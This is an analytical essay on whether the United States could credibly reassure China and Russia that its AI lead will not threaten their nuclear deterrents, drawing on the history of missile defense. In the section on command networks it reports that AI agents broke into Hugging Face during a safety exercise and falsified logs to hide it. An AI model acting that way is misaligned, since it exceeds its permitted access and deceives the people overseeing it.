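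Russia's refusals after 2001 are weak evidence of whether it was frightened or only wanted a grievance. Suppose a frightened Russia would have refused a reversible offer 80 percent of the time, and a Russia that only wanted a grievance would have refused it 95 percent of the time. An American who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then have put the chance that Russia only wanted a grievance at just 54 percent after a refusal. If a frightened Russia would have refused a lasting cap 20 percent of the time, and a Russia that only wanted a grievance 80 percent of the time, a refusal would have raised that estimate to 80 percent.

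Russia's request for technical criteria in 2011 gave Washington a chance to run this test. If Russia wanted only a grievance, it was taking a risk by asking for terms the United States might accept, though Russian officials may have counted on the Senate to refuse. The United States could have proposed a cap of 100 homeland interceptors for ten years, more than twice the 44 it went on to build. The dispute over interceptors on ships would have remained, and the Senate might well have rejected the cap. But the cap would have allowed every interceptor planned for Alaska and California, and a Russian refusal would have given NATO's doubters better evidence of bad faith than the refusals of site visits did.

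## What does the record show about assurances on AI?

When the United States built missile interceptors, it told Russia and China that the interceptors were meant for use against others. In their public statements on artificial intelligence (AI) around two summits in the autumn of 2026, American officials made no equivalent promise to leave Russian and Chinese nuclear forces alone. They agreed with China that people should stay in charge of military decisions, and they said that the United States had to keep its lead.

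### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. They did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

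On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the two countries compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On November 19 Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, and Putin joined them for the first summit of the three leaders. In their joint *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text does not mention AI.

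The next day Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer version from China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Washington and Moscow argued for more than a year about what Rice and Gates had offered in conversation in October 2007, and an unwritten understanding on AI could easily lead to a similar quarrel.

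Even if put in writing, the understanding would not protect any country's deterrent, because it covers who makes a decision without limiting what they may decide. An American president could use AI to find China's missiles, plan an attack on them and guide the weapons without breaking the promise, as long as he gave the order himself. The same is true of the November 2024 statement in which President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both understandings address the danger that a machine starts a war by mistake, but missile defense made Russia and China fear a deliberate American attack.

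### Talk of winning

American leaders spoke much more forcefully about staying ahead. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters after the summit, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his abbreviation for super intelligence, and Bessent saying, "We must stay ahead." On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

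Trump may have been thinking mainly of money, since he also rejected any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". But in September Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that winning included winning a war.

Bessent justified the AI lead as defensive. He said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best protection was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Washington had also described its missile interceptors as defensive, but Bush could tell Beijing that they were meant for North Korea, whereas Bessent said openly that the AI lead was for use against Chinese systems.

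China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had published the government's views on AI security a year earlier, in the same white paper as its arms control policy. At Shenzhen, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism among the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Beijing still insists that Washington and Moscow cut their much larger arsenals before it accepts limits on its own. In May, Xi and Putin accused the United States of threatening strategic stability with its planned interceptors, according to Gulf Today's *xi and putin condemn americas irresponsible n policy at summit* (2026).

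### A promise for after the race

People in the AI industry have been more explicit than officials about what a lead in AI might do to a rival's arsenal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an influential series of essays, in June 2024. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably let its owner "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". He thought a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance" and that even a few months might be enough.

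Aschenbrenner proposed an assurance rather than such an attack. Once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win", it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. Washington would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

The offer would be hard to believe because Washington would make it when its rivals could no longer do anything if it broke its word. Promises from strong states already have this problem, and this one would come from a state stronger than any before it. A rival that heard about the plan in advance would have a motive to stop the United States from reaching that position. Aschenbrenner saw this danger, and he intended his deal partly to head off "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects.

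He thought an earlier treaty was unrealistic because cheating would be too easy and too rewarding. During the Cold War, each superpower had thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have changed little. If a lead of months in AI were decisive, a secret program could give one side that lead. This is a good argument against relying on a treaty, but it applies just as well to his own deal, which a much stronger United States could abandon whenever it liked.

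In February 2026 OpenAI published a more cautious paper, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), which drew on interviews with generals, former officials and heads of nuclear weapons laboratories. It warned that AI might help expose missile submarines and asked AI companies to help governments understand what was coming. It gave no assurance that anyone would refrain from using such a capability.

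An AI company could not give a complete assurance, because only the government could promise what the armed forces would do. OpenAI could refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for nuclear targeting, but the Pentagon could then turn to a competitor.

### How could AI threaten an arsenal?

A state that wanted to disarm its rival would have to find the weapons, destroy them or cut them off from their commanders, and intercept whatever was left. AI might help with each of these tasks, though not equally.

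A mobile launcher that can drive 20 kilometers in the 30 minutes between a satellite's picture and an attacker's next look could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometers. If the delay were three minutes, the area would shrink to about 13 square kilometers, because it depends on the square of the time. But AI can shorten only part of the delay. If the attacker spends 20 of the 30 minutes waiting for the next satellite and ten studying the picture, software that cuts those ten minutes to one would still leave about 620 square kilometers. The attacker would need more satellites to shrink the area much further, and a missile's flight time would add to the delay.

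Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. The American-led coalition defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 31 tanks. However, the coalition had no confirmed kills against Iraq's mobile missiles. Better technology helped much less against an enemy that was hiding than against one that fought in the open.

Submarines are harder to detect because water blocks radar and light. Pruet and colleagues discussed superconducting sensors as one possible way to find them. These sensors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, but they have to be kept very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI might help chemists find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, and it has shown promise, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. AI could also combine faint signals from many kinds of sensors.

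The paper describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The United States would have as much to fear from this as anyone. The paper lists three NATO countries and Russia, but not China, as relying on hidden submarines as a central part of deterrence.

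AI might help missile defenses tell warheads from decoys, but it could not detect a movement too small for the radar to have recorded. Aschenbrenner also imagined robot factories producing "thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile". American industry is far from that capacity, as the slow production of Dark Eagle shows.

Attacks on command networks would need the least new hardware. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Unlike Hugging Face, a nuclear command system need not be on the public internet. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, points out that governments can "air-gap" such systems, or physically disconnect them from other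 networks. This protection is imperfect because people still have to carry data and spare parts across the gap.

### How much would have to go right?

Destroying most of an arsenal is far easier than destroying all of it. Suppose a country has 300 missiles with one warhead each, and an attacker has the same independent chance of disabling each of them:

| Chance of disabling each missile | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
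|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

If the attacker disables each missile with 99 percent reliability, firing four interceptors at every survivor raises the chance that no warhead gets through from 5 percent to about 83 percent, under the favorable assumptions used earlier for the American system. Good decoys would lower that chance. But an AI that improved the first strike would make an existing defense more threatening, even if the United States added no interceptors.

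The chances of stopping each missile might not be independent. If every missile waits for orders from one network, a successful attack on that network could stop them all, unless there was an unexpected backup. No general could test the attack software against the enemy's real system beforehand, so he would be asking a president to risk several cities on whether it worked.

Specialists disagree about whether AI could ever meet this standard. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation, which none has been able to do so far. In a companion post, Pimpale defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to disable every other country's nuclear weapons at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. By that definition, disarming China would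 not be enough for the United States, because it would still face Russia's nuclear weapons.

IAPS is more doubtful. It considers an attack in which tiny drones set off small explosions to jam missile launchers, and judges that the drones would probably miss some launchers. The rival could then have dozens of warheads left and would be likely to fire them. The attacker would also have to finish its preparations before the rival noticed and intervened.

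Even a limited attack could escalate. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons might strike targets connected with nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a machine's analysis over their own. A president could have the final say, as Trump and Xi agreed, and still approve an attack because a program had overstated its chances of success.

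Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* and discussed it with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Their interviewer, Rodriguez, summarizes their view that AI could make the nuclear world much more dangerous without undermining deterrence at all. Frightened governments might build more weapons, adopt riskier postures and have very little time to respond to a warning as a result.

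American interceptors could not have stopped a Russian retaliatory strike, but Russia still built Avangard and used the interceptors to justify modernizing its forces. Similarly, a government that expects AI to expose its mobile missiles in ten years may respond long before anyone knows whether AI can do it.

### Where the comparison with missile defense holds

Prompt strike weapons alarmed Russia partly because the Pentagon had not decided what they were for. AI has even more possible uses. A model that analyzes satellite pictures of wheat fields can be adapted to look for missile launchers, so a statement about its purpose reveals little about what it could do.

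The program is also meant to grow. Clinton's negotiators offered Russia a ceiling of 100 interceptors while planning to raise it. American leaders have named no ceiling for AI and have promised to stay ahead of China, however fast China moves. Chinese experts who discounted American restraint on missile defense because they thought it reflected technical limits would have more reason to discount American restraint on AI.

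Statements to a domestic audience can undo an assurance on either missile defense or AI. When Trump said in 2019 that he wanted to destroy any missile launched at the United States, most Chinese experts thought it was a prepared statement of policy. They could read even more into his remark that "whoever wins SI wins", which he emphasized by adding, "Remember that."

### Where it breaks down

An assurance about AI itself is much harder to check than one about interceptors. Satellites can photograph the silos that hold interceptors, but anyone with a copy of an AI program and enough chips can run it. Pruet and colleagues note that a discovery made inside a small data center might be impossible for a rival to see from outside.

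Software alone cannot destroy a missile in its silo. An attacker would still need satellites to find launchers, ocean sensors to find submarines, and missiles or drones to hit them. Most of that equipment is large, takes years to build and is visible during testing. Only an attack on command networks could do without this equipment. A rival could therefore count the weapons that AI would direct almost as easily as it could count interceptors, though the AI itself would be harder to count.

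Speed is a more serious difference. Russia had time to respond as the American missile defense program developed. A forum essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, argues that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to keep protecting their retaliatory forces, but that AI-driven research could take that time away. The United States might make years or decades of technological progress before Russia or China could disperse their weapons or build new ones.

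Armed forces may adopt the technology more slowly than laboratories invent it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told OpenAI's interviewers that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Dark Eagle reached the Army years late, and designing gliders faster would not have removed the delays in building and testing them. The time available to a rival will probably shrink, but by less than one would expect from the speed of AI research alone.

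Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. Investors would pay for most of this work even if Washington had no military plans, so a state with limited aims and one with expansive aims would both have booming AI industries. A Chinese analyst can therefore learn little about American intentions from the industry's growth.

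AI companies also make it harder to tell what America wants. An essayist who predicts that AI will defeat nuclear deterrents does not speak for the government, but Chinese readers may wonder whether he is saying what officials will not. Founders and investors gain from making the technology sound powerful. When the Pentagon exaggerated what a weapon could do, Moscow knew whom to ask about it, but it is less clear whom Beijing should ask about these claims.

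AI's civilian uses make American investment in it less alarming, since a country might want AI for medicine or manufacturing. They also make restraint harder to accept. A cap on interceptors would have given the United States less protection against North Korea, whereas a cap on AI could mean giving up economic growth and new drugs. Any government would be reluctant to do that, so other countries could infer little from its refusal about whether it meant to disarm anyone. Accepting a cap on AI would be a very informative concession, but it is much less likely.

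Finally, China now has a large AI program, whereas in 2001 it had almost nothing to trade for a limit on interceptors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both countries therefore have something to limit, as Washington and Moscow did with long-range missiles under START. Being this close also makes China less willing to settle for second place.

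China could also use AI defensively. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that countries may restore the balance with the same technologies that threaten them, "although how is not yet fully apparent". For example, China might use AI to design better decoys, or to work out when American satellites are overhead and move its launchers accordingly.

Russia has less to bargain with than China if Trump was right to suggest that no country other than China was close to the United States in AI. But it has more than 5,000 warheads, against China's 600 or so. The size of that arsenal gave Russia time to wait when the issue was missile defense, and it would probably give Russia more time than China with AI too, unless AI made Russia's command network vulnerable.

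### Would a weaker state wait?

A rival that doesn't believe the assurance may consider attacking before the United States can use its advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe a simple case in which one country leads in AI and another can either wait or try to cripple the leader's program. The weaker country has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, but more reason if a sudden jump would give the leader a decisive advantage.

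A rough version with numbers shows what an assurance would have to accomplish. Let *c* be the chance that the leader gains the ability to disarm its rival, *h* the chance that it would use that ability, and *L* the rival's loss if it did. The rival does better by attacking first when *c* × *h* × *L* is larger than the cost of the attack. The table sets *L* at 100 and the cost at 20, and borrows its values for *h* from the earlier example of how a rival should respond to statements and caps:

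| What the weaker country believes | *c* | *h* | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve gradually | 0.1 | 0.50 | 5 | Wait |
| AI will probably bring a sudden advantage | 0.5 | 0.50 | 25 | Attack |
| The same, after a statement of peaceful aims | 0.5 | 0.49 | 24.5 | Attack |
| The same, after the leader accepts a costly binding limit | 0.5 | 0.11 | 5.5 | Wait |

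A verbal promise hardly changes the result. The rival could also lower *c* itself, by hiding its missiles better or making its command system more secure, without having to trust anyone.

These numbers understate what an attacker would usually lose. Bombing American data centers could start a nuclear war, in which case the attacker's loss would also be close to 100 and waiting would be better in every row. A cyberattack or a bribed employee would carry less risk, so sabotage is the more plausible danger.

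The leader might also feel pressure to hurry. In Lawfare in March 2025, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib considered the possibility that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can, would be tempted to attack before its rivals developed their own. They then asked how far nuclear weapons would deter it. It is harder to reassure others about a lead that will soon disappear than about a permanent one, because the leader has to use it before it is gone.

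### What could Washington offer?

The measures now under discussion mostly deal with accidents. The day before the Shenzhen summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) recommended that the United States, China and Russia commit to human control over the use of nuclear weapons and hold senior-level talks on the risks from AI. It also proposed that each country regularly check its own nuclear systems for ways that AI could cause them to fail. These steps are sensible and don't require the governments to trust each other, but they don't limit any country's ability to disarm a rival.

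The new incident channel could help a government tell an accident from an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant who studies Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents. The countries would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said an incident involving nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The channel would be useful if an American AI agent entered a Chinese military network on its own, but less useful if Chinese officials suspected that Washington had sent it.

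A pledge not to attack nuclear command systems would address the real fear more directly. It would have the usual weaknesses of a statement, and the other side might learn of a violation only when its orders failed to arrive. But if China found American software hidden in its command network, it would have proof of bad faith, and American officials would have to consider that risk before planting any. China would have to help make the pledge workable, because it reportedly uses the same command system for nuclear missiles and conventional anti-ship missiles, and the Pentagon is unlikely to promise not to attack the anti-ship missiles in a war over Taiwan.

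Limits on computing power would be more convincing because the United States would give up more by accepting them. Large data centers use enormous amounts of electricity and are difficult to hide. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output a country can produce and how quickly it could turn its computers to national purposes in an emergency. They propose these measures for understanding national power, but inspectors could use similar ones.

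A limit on chips becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If better algorithms doubled what each chip could do every year, a country that kept to a fixed number of chips would have eight times the capability after three years. Inspectors could count the chips without learning what ran on them, and companies would resist letting foreigners look.

Neither government wants a cap, either. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and his administration is restricting China's supply of chips to preserve the American advantage. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips, and if Washington offered a mutual limit now, Beijing might see it as an attempt to keep China in second place.

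Limiting the weapons that AI would need for a disarming strike would be more practical. Interceptors are easier to count than algorithms, and limits on them would keep some of their value even if AI improved faster than expected. In *US China 1st Nuclear Steps*, Matthew Bunn (2025), a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, lists possible first steps between Washington and Beijing, including talks on the "indissoluble relationship" between offensive and defensive forces and a promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. Neither step deals with AI directly, but both would address part of the danger it creates.

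Satellites complicate this approach because the United States needs them to watch for missile launches and check treaties, but a satellite that can verify how many launchers China has may also help find them in a war. China would have to accept some exposure in peacetime to get limits it could verify, and AI makes that exposure more dangerous by extracting more information from each image.

### The case against the comparison

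There are good reasons to think that missile defense is a poor guide for AI. In 2001 Washington made a specific claim about a specific system, and Russian and American physicists could argue about how fast an interceptor flew. With AI, there is no single system to examine. It may be more like electricity or the computer, which changed the balance of power without any government promising not to use them against its rivals' weapons.

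Pruet and colleagues make a similar comparison with the marine chronometer, which let sailors find their longitude accurately. It was invented for commercial navigation, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. An assurance about chronometers would have been absurd, because the countries in danger needed to know about the ships.

The United States has had better computers than Russia for decades and has used them to design missiles, interceptors and sensors. Moscow has mostly directed its demands at the interceptors and prompt strike weapons rather than the computers. If AI follows the same pattern, Russia and China may never ask for a promise about it, and Washington would gain nothing by offering one.

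Diplomacy could also achieve little if either extreme forecast about AI is right. Rivals will have no way to enforce a promise if superintelligence gives its owner the dominance that Aschenbrenner expects, and they won't need one to keep their arsenals safe if AI turns out to be useful but ordinary. Assurances would matter mainly between these extremes, when AI has made a first strike somewhat more plausible and nobody knows how much more plausible it will become.

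That uncertain period could last a long time, as it has with missile defense. Russian and Chinese planners would meanwhile have to decide what to build based on the American satellites, interceptors and missiles they could see and a guess about what AI would add. The United States can do little about that guess. It could limit the equipment, as Moscow asked in 2011, but it has not offered to cap interceptors since it left the ABM Treaty.
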